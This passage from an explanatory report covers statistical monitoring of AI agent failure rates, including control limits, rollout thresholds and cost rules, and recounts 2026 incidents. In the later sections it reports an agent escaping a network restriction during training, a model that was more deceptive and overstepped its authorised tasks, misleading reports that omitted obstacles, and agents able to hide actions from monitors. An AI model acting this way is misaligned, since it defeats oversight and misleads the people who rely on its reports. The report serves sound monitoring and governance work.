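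In the tests, harmless-looking rewordings of the same question could also change p by several powers of ten, so a test with one version of each question can miss most of the risk. The method needs access to the model's weights, which an operator that rents its model doesn't have. The tests covered only single replies from fairly small models.

### Choosing between rare-event estimators

An estimate that is ten times too low usually does more harm than one that is ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that takes this into account. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

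∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The evaluator sets α, which controls how heavily the penalty weighs underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor are penalized about equally. When α is 2, an estimate ten times too low is penalized nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is zero, which is common when a method finds no failures. Older penalties become infinite at zero, so they can't be used to rank methods that produce zero estimates.

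The best method depended on α. The researchers' own estimator did best or tied for best when the penalties were equal, but an older one that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more. The researchers tested only tiny models of one to four layers, on the probability of producing a single chosen word or word fragment, so this ranking may not hold for current systems.

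The penalty can also be applied to the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with equal weight for rare and common behaviours. With α = 2, the simulation's total penalty is nearly three times the total from using the predecessor's rate as the forecast. Calculator hacking accounts for 80 percent of the simulation's total, and without it the simulation would have the lower penalty.

### From a forecast to a first limit

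Suppose the agent service's operator replays 2 million past tasks with a new model and counts 40 failures. The forecast is 20 failures per million tasks, or 4 a week, the same as the old model's rate.

The prior should be much wider than the 40 failures in the replay alone would suggest, because real use may differ from the replay. Counting them as real failures would give a gamma prior with a = 40 and b = 10 weeks, under which the rate has a 95 percent probability of being between 2.9 and 5.3 a week. That range allows only for chance in the replay. If the median error is a factor of 1.5, the true rate should have only a 50 percent probability of being between 2.7 and 6 a week.

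A gamma prior with a = 3 and b = 0.75 meets this condition and has a mean of 4. A lognormal prior with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale would also work. It puts 75 percent of errors within a factor of 2, which matches the share of GPT-5.4 forecasts that were that close (15 of 20). The gamma prior is easier to update as failure counts come in.

This prior has the same weight as a record of 3 failures in three quarters of a week, so the replay of 2 million tasks counts for about as much as 150,000 real tasks.

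The next table gives the control limits for a record that matches the forecast of 4 failures a week. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 350 each week.

| Real record so far | Operator acts at | Chance of a signal that week if the true rate is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.4 percent |
| 1 week | 14 | 3 percent |
| 2 weeks | 13 | 6 percent |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 6 percent |
| 8 weeks | 12 | 11 percent |

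In the first week, the limit can catch only a failure rate far above the forecast, and it would almost certainly miss a doubling. If the real rate were 21 times the forecast, as with calculator hacking, the service would have about 84 failures and the operator would know at once.

The limits also rise after bad results. If the first week had 6 failures instead of 4, the operator would act at 16 instead of 14. The operator should therefore also calculate the probability that the failure rate exceeds a fixed ceiling of 6 a week. Before the model has done any real tasks, this probability is 17 percent. The next table uses the five invented counts from earlier examples.

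| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Probability of exceeding the ceiling, forecast and counts | 28% | 52% | 35% | 59% | 64% |
| Same probability, counts alone (flat prior) | 61% | 77% | 56% | 77% | 80% |

The forecast keeps the operator from reacting to a single week with 6 failures, but from the second week most of the evidence comes from the real counts. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more often too low than too high, and the median real rate was about a fifth above the predicted one, so a cautious operator might also raise its forecast.

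### Discounting the predecessor's record

An operator without a simulation can use the old model's record at a reduced weight, which statisticians call a power prior. It multiplies both the failures and the weeks by a number δ between 0 and 1. (The name comes from raising the old data's likelihood to the power δ.) For the agent service's 100 failures in 25 weeks, this gives

a = 100δ and b = 25δ

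| Weight δ | Equivalent record | Operator acts in the first week at | Time to recognise a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 failures in 25 weeks | 12 | 25 weeks |
| 20 percent | 20 failures in 5 weeks | 12 | 5 weeks |
| 3 percent | 3 failures in 0.75 weeks | 17 | under a week |

The last column shows roughly how long the probability of exceeding the ceiling takes to reach 50 percent when failures average 8 a week. A high weight gives a tight limit on failures in any single week but makes the operator slow to conclude that the new model is worse.

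A weight of 3 percent gives the same prior as the simulation did, and the GPT-5.4 results suggest that this weight is about right. The predecessor's rates also had a median error of 1.5, so they too should count as about 3 failures. If the old model had 1,000 failures on record, the right weight would be only 0.3 percent, because a longer record of the old model gives no more information about how the new one differs. This estimate comes from one release of a chat service, so an operator that has replaced several models should use the changes in its own rates instead.

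The old rate for severe failures is itself uncertain because it is based on only 5 events. Allowing for both sources of error gives a prior of about 2 failures in 10 weeks, or a weight of 40 percent. With this prior, the probability that the new model's severe failure rate exceeds 2 per million is 9 percent before it has completed any tasks.

### Limits during a staged rollout

Suppose the agent service's new model handles 5 percent of tasks in the first week, 25 percent in the second and all of them in the third. The next table gives limits set in advance from the forecast prior, with the same 1 in 350 chance of a false alarm at each stage.

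| Share of tasks | Expected failures | Operator acts at | Chance of a signal, doubled rate | Chance of a signal, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 percent | 32 percent |
| 25 percent | 1 | 7 | 0.5 percent | 87 percent |
| 100 percent | 4 | 17 | 0.4 percent | nearly 100 percent |

The operator has a 91 percent chance of catching a tenfold increase before the full release. By then the new model would have caused about 12 failures on average, compared with 40 in one week of full use. The operator has almost no chance of catching a doubling. Two weeks at these small shares cover only 60,000 tasks, and by the rule of three, even if none of them fail, the operator can't rule out a rate of 50 per million.

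A staged rollout limits the damage from a very bad model but gives the operator little evidence about whether a new model is slightly worse than the old one. To detect smaller differences, the operator needs to keep the new model on a larger share of tasks for several weeks, assign tasks randomly between the two models, and compare their failure rates.

### Where the forecasts fail

Forecasts from past traffic can't include uses that the new model makes possible. Suppose a new model can edit video, and this soon makes up a tenth of all tasks. If video tasks fail at 200 per million and the others at 20, the overall rate is 38 per million, well above the ceiling of 30. A replay of old tasks would still predict 20. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a large jump in what a model can do. Even without such a jump, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more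 during one model's release than between successive models, so they suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

Longer agent tasks are also difficult to simulate because deployment simulation replays a single reply, while an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to some services.

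A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6 percent. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic, but it doesn't test whether forecasts of agents' failure rates are accurate. The published comparison of forecasts with real rates covers only chat.

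Past traffic may also contain no request that would trigger a given failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Replaying more of the riskiest conversations, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling, would help only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky. Replaying past traffic will not reveal a failure triggered by a new tool or a new kind of request, so both OpenAI documents recommend keeping adversarial tests alongside the simulation.

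## When should crossing a limit lead to action?

Crossing a control limit is a reason to look for a cause. Whether the operator should also restrict or stop the service depends on how much harm the failures do, which failure counts don't measure. A service that puts duplicate entries in calendars and one that sends wrong doses to pharmacies could have identical control charts, but the pharmacy service needs a lower ceiling on its failure rate.

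The failure record is also a poor basis for setting the ceiling when a service improves. If an update cut the agent service's failures from 4 a week to 1, a new baseline would give a control limit of 4, and a week with 5 failures would be a signal. The operator's ceiling would still be an average of 6 a week, because each failure does as much harm as before.

### Ways to derive a ceiling

The most direct way is to start from the harm per failure. If a task is worth v to customers, the operator will accept losing a share s of that value to failures, and a failure costs h on average, then

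ceiling = s × v / h

Suppose each task at the agent service is worth $0.60, and the operator will accept losing a tenth of that, $0.06, to ordinary failures. If an ordinary failure costs $2,000, the ceiling on the ordinary failure rate is 0.06/2,000, or 30 per million tasks. If the operator accepts the same loss from severe failures, which cost $30,000 each, the ceiling for those is 2 per million.

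The average harm is hard to estimate because a few large losses can dominate it. If four of the five severe failures cost $10,000 each and one cost $110,000, the average is $30,000. Without the $110,000 failure, the average would be $10,000 and the ceiling would triple to 6 per million. The formula also weighs customers' gains against losses that may fall on other people, and it requires putting a price on harms such as injury.

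An operator can instead decide how many severe failures it is prepared to cause in a year and divide by the number of tasks. The agent service completes about 10.4 million tasks a year, so a limit of 21 severe failures a year also gives a ceiling of 2 per million. If use grew tenfold, the same total would require a ceiling of 0.2 per million, whereas a fixed rate of 2 per million would permit 208 severe failures a year. But a fixed total is stricter on one large service than on ten small ones doing the same work, and a company could evade it by dividing its service into ten.

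Using a human benchmark avoids the need to put a price on harm. If human assistants made 60 such mistakes per million tasks and the operator wanted its agents to make half as many, the ceiling would again be 30. But the Waymo comparisons showed that a benchmark depends heavily on which people it includes and how many of their mistakes go unreported. An average rate also ignores timing. A faulty release can cause a year's worth of failures in an afternoon, whereas people mostly make mistakes one at a time.

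The previous model's failure rate is the easiest benchmark to obtain, but it only describes past variation. It can serve as a ceiling only if someone has judged that model acceptable on other grounds. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on a model released in November 2026, which "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations", meaning tests of whether a model acts as its developer and user intend. Thezvi argues that similar scores indicate lost ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The report also found more signs that the new model could recognise tests. Even if the tests were perfect, similar scores would show only that little had changed.

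Finally, a law can impose a ceiling, with the advantage that competitors must meet it too. But legislators know much less about an operator's tasks than the operator does, and a single number would suit few services.

### The cost rule

Once there is a ceiling, the operator can compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Let q be the probability that the failure rate exceeds the ceiling, U the cost of an unneeded intervention, and M the extra cost of missing a real excess instead of dealing with it. On average, the mistake of waiting costs qM and the mistake of intervening costs (1 − q)U. Intervening is better when qM is larger, which means

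q > U / (U + M)

If missing an excess does 20 times as much harm as intervening unnecessarily, the operator should act once the probability of an excess passes 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

This falls between the two answers for the 5 severe failures. The next table gives the average costs in multiples of U.

| Prior | Probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of intervening | Better choice |
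|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' | 4.5 percent | 0.90 | 0.96 | Wait |
| Flat | 6.7 percent | 1.34 | 0.93 | Intervene |

The operator still has to choose a prior when using the cost rule. Intervening costs barely more than waiting if Jeffreys' prior is right, whereas waiting costs 0.41 more than intervening if the flat prior is right, so an operator with no firm view should intervene. The choice of prior changes the decision only when the cost ratio is between about 14 and 21. Under either prior, the operator should wait at a ratio of 10 and intervene at 30.

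The ratio of 20 is plausible for a cheap intervention. Under the flat prior, if the severe rate is above 2 per million, the average excess is 0.33 per million, or 3.4 extra severe failures a year. At $30,000 each, they cost about $102,000. A $5,000 audit of the agents' permissions that removed the excess would save $97,000, or 19 times its cost.

An operator that doesn't want to use a prior can instead compare thresholds by their yearly cost. Suppose that once a year the rate of ordinary failures doubles and stays doubled until the weekly chart signals. Each week of delay adds 4 failures at $2,000 each, and each false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate. The earlier run lengths give the following yearly costs.

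| Operator acts when the weekly count reaches | False alarms | Delay in detecting the doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $13,000 | $14,400 | $27,400 |
| 9 | $5,500 | $20,000 | $25,500 |
| 10 | $2,100 | $28,000 | $30,100 |
| 11 | $700 | $43,200 | $43,900 |

The cheapest threshold is 9, and the three-sigma chart, which signals at 11, costs about 70 percent more. If each false alarm cost $50,000, for example because the operator withdrew the current version each time, the cheapest threshold would be 10, and 11 would cost only slightly more. This method requires a guess about how often the rate changes and by how much, in place of the prior.

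### Choosing a response

An operator needs several thresholds because responses differ in cost. The next table shows how probable an excess must be to justify each response, for the small excess in the audit example and for a severe failure rate of 10 per million. That rate would cause about 83 more severe failures a year than the ceiling allows, at a cost of $2.5 million. The response costs are invented, except that stopping for a week forfeits 200,000 tasks worth $0.60 each.

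| Response | Cost | Small excess (0.33 per million) | Large excess (8 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and repair | $5,000 | 5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Require human approval for risky actions | $25,000 | 24 percent | 1 percent |
| Return to the earlier version | $50,000 | 49 percent | 2 percent |
| Stop the service for a week | $120,000 | Never | 5 percent |

Each figure assumes that the response would remove the excess failures and that the alternative is to do nothing for a year. If an investigation would probably work, a more expensive response must justify its additional cost. The operator can therefore usually start with the cheapest response and move to the next if the failures continue. Starting with the cheapest is unwise when the possible excess is so large that a week's delay would cost more than the stronger response.

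The operator should also decide in advance who may order each response. An engineer on duty at night can't make much use of a rule that requires managers to meet before anyone restores the earlier version.

### Error budgets for frequent failures

Software companies have long used graded responses to frequent, minor failures. In site reliability engineering, a discipline that began at Google, each service has an error budget, the number of failures its reliability target allows over a period such as four weeks.

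The agent service's minor failures, which normally affect 2 percent of its 1 million weekly outputs, suit this method. If the operator's target is at most 2.5 percent over four weeks, the budget is 2.5 percent of 4 million outputs, or 100,000 failures. A normal period uses 80,000, leaving 20,000 for risks such as trying a new model. If the service uses up the budget, the team releases only repairs until the count falls back within the budget.

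The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts four weeks. Normal operation has a burn rate of 0.8. If a faulty release raised the failure rate to 20 percent, the burn rate would be 8 and the whole budget would last three and a half days.

Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) recommends running several alerts at once, so that engineers learn quickly about sudden faults and eventually about slow ones. For the minor failures, these alerts would work as follows.

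| Share of the budget used | Failures | Failure rate that triggers the alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent in one hour | 2,000 | 34 percent | Call an engineer at once |
| 5 percent in six hours | 5,000 | 14 percent | Call an engineer at once |
| 10 percent in three days | 10,000 | 2.3 percent | Schedule an investigation |

The faulty release would trigger the six-hour alert after about four hours. The three-day alert's threshold is close to the 2.3 percent upper limit on the chart adjusted for overdispersion, so harmless fluctuations should rarely trigger it.

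A budget works for minor failures because they are numerous, easy to repair and similar to one another. Ordinary failures are a borderline case. Their ceiling of 30 per million allows 24 failures in four weeks, and a service that still averaged 16 would exceed 24 by chance in about 2 percent of four-week periods.

Budgets don't suit severe failures. A ceiling of 2 per million allows 1.6 failures in four weeks, and a service at its baseline rate of 1 per million would exceed that budget, with two or more failures, in 19 percent of periods. A budget also lets a team take more risk when it has had fewer failures than allowed. This is reasonable for formatting errors, but no operator should try a risky release because its budget still allows for the deletion of a customer database.

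### Stopping after one catastrophic failure

Some failures are so harmful that the operator should stop the service after one, without first testing whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose an agent wipes a hospital's records, at a cost of $100 million, and stopping the service costs $120,000 a week. Stopping for a week is then worthwhile if the chance of another such failure in that week is above 0.12 percent.

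If the first failure happened after 25 weeks of use, the chance of another in the following week is 7.5 percent under a flat prior and 5.7 percent under Jeffreys' prior. Both are at least about 50 times the break-even probability. The rate is still very uncertain, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 22 percent a week, but stopping is justified at nearly every rate in that range.

The failure also shows that such harm can happen. The operator should restart the system once it has found how the harm happened, fixed the cause and tested the fix. Waiting for weeks without such a failure would not be enough, because by the rule of three it would take about 2,500 of them (48 years) to show that the weekly risk was below 0.12 percent.

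Such an event has to be defined narrowly. If the agent service stopped for a week after every severe failure, it would stop five times for every 25 weeks of operation. The stops would cost $600,000, or four times the harm the five failures did. A workable rule lists a few events in advance, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring, and requires only an investigation after other severe failures.

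### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 began with events of this kind, not with a rate that crossed a limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites two reasons for concern, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

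A single event also led to the next pause. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The agent service would complete about 3,000 tasks in two and a half hours, so an operator should measure how long it takes to act on an alert as well as to get one.

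OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A restart after a single event requires a test of the cause, and this was one, although "trivially" doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

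InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch, says Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. But the company said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, so the delay isn't evidence of a failure threshold.

OpenAI came closer to a decision about rates when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, which may help explain why it also went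 further than it should. Neither report gives a number for the bar.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). One complaint about GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to users. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but without a published limit, outsiders can't check whether it met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed.

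### What is public about numerical thresholds

OpenAI's published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do rather than how often it fails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of capability and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks that come with them. OpenAI's leadership and its advisers are left to judge what failure rate is acceptable.

The company has since moved towards safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says such documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also says these arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes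 a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

A safety case could state a numerical ceiling on the failure rate and give evidence that the rate is below it. The agent service's case might claim a severe failure rate below 2 per million and cite the 5 failures in 5 million tasks. A reviewer could then object to the ceiling, the prior or the count, which isn't possible when the limit has no number.

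On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested defining the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures capability, so even a precise limit on it would not determine how many failures are acceptable. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

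None of these accounts gives a failure rate at which OpenAI or Anthropic would pause training or withdraw a model. The companies may use such numbers internally, but an operator can't copy them.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but leaves the provider to judge what is acceptable. A provider could monitor its system with any of the control charts described earlier, but would still have to justify a ceiling on the failure rate separately.

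The Act's reporting duty depends on single events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares this duty with the laws of California and New York.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
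| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set a threshold for a single event of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version dropped it. None of these definitions or deadlines refers to a failure rate. Under the EU's definition, an operator must report a death caused by its agents even if this happens only once in a billion tasks, but need not report harmless failures that occur in one task out of ten.

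The laws also treat near misses differently. The EU's definition covers only harm that has happened, while California's also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Near misses are valuable for monitoring rare and severe failures because they happen more often than the failures themselves. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI, unlike other high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

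Proposals for incident reports have similar gaps. Sidhu and colleagues compare templates from the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All three cover the timeline, the system, the causes and the impact. Exposure isn't among these shared elements, so a regulator could count incidents from such reports but not calculate a rate. The paper proposes its own monitoring guidelines and reporting template, and lists as an open problem whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. This would have to be settled before a law could set a ceiling on failures.

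### Incentives to miscount

A target changes the behaviour of the people who report whether they met it. Suppose the agent service's team has a budget of 24 ordinary failures in four weeks and records 27. It could meet the target by relabelling three of them as customer errors. It could also count automatic retries as new tasks, which lowers the failure rate without preventing any failures, or postpone an improvement to the checker that would detect more failures. Each of these decisions might look reasonable by itself.

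The cost rule is open to the same pressure, because the operator pays for an intervention while other people suffer much of the harm. If the agent service's operator bore only a fifth of the cost of a missed excess, its own cost ratio would be 4 instead of 20, and it would wait to intervene until the probability of an excess reached 20 percent instead of 4.8 percent.

Competition could also tempt any operator to raise its limit when a rival accepts more failures, although the operator's own failures would do just as much harm. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also considers what to do if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

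Published counts of OpenAI's incidents can't show a trend because they lack a common definition and variously count disclosures, affected organisations and alleged incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported six disclosures and a new internal reporting process in September. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's own review of past activity. A regulator that punished a company simply for a rising count would discourage such reviews.

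Several safeguards can make a target harder to manipulate:

- People whose pay and promotion don't depend on the target classify the failures.
- When a definition changes, the operator counts under both definitions for a while and converts the target.
- Reviewers check a random sample of the failures that someone removed from the count or downgraded.
- The operator compares its monitor's count with reports from users and staff.

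Counting only the incidents that automatic monitors report can leave out many others. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

Outside assessors provide a stronger check if they can see the raw records and publish what they find. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal systems. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say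 so. The blogger considers this less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Access to the monitoring itself matters, as an earlier outside review shows. The Straits Times reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. No threshold on the failure count could have caught failures hidden this way, because they would never have been counted.
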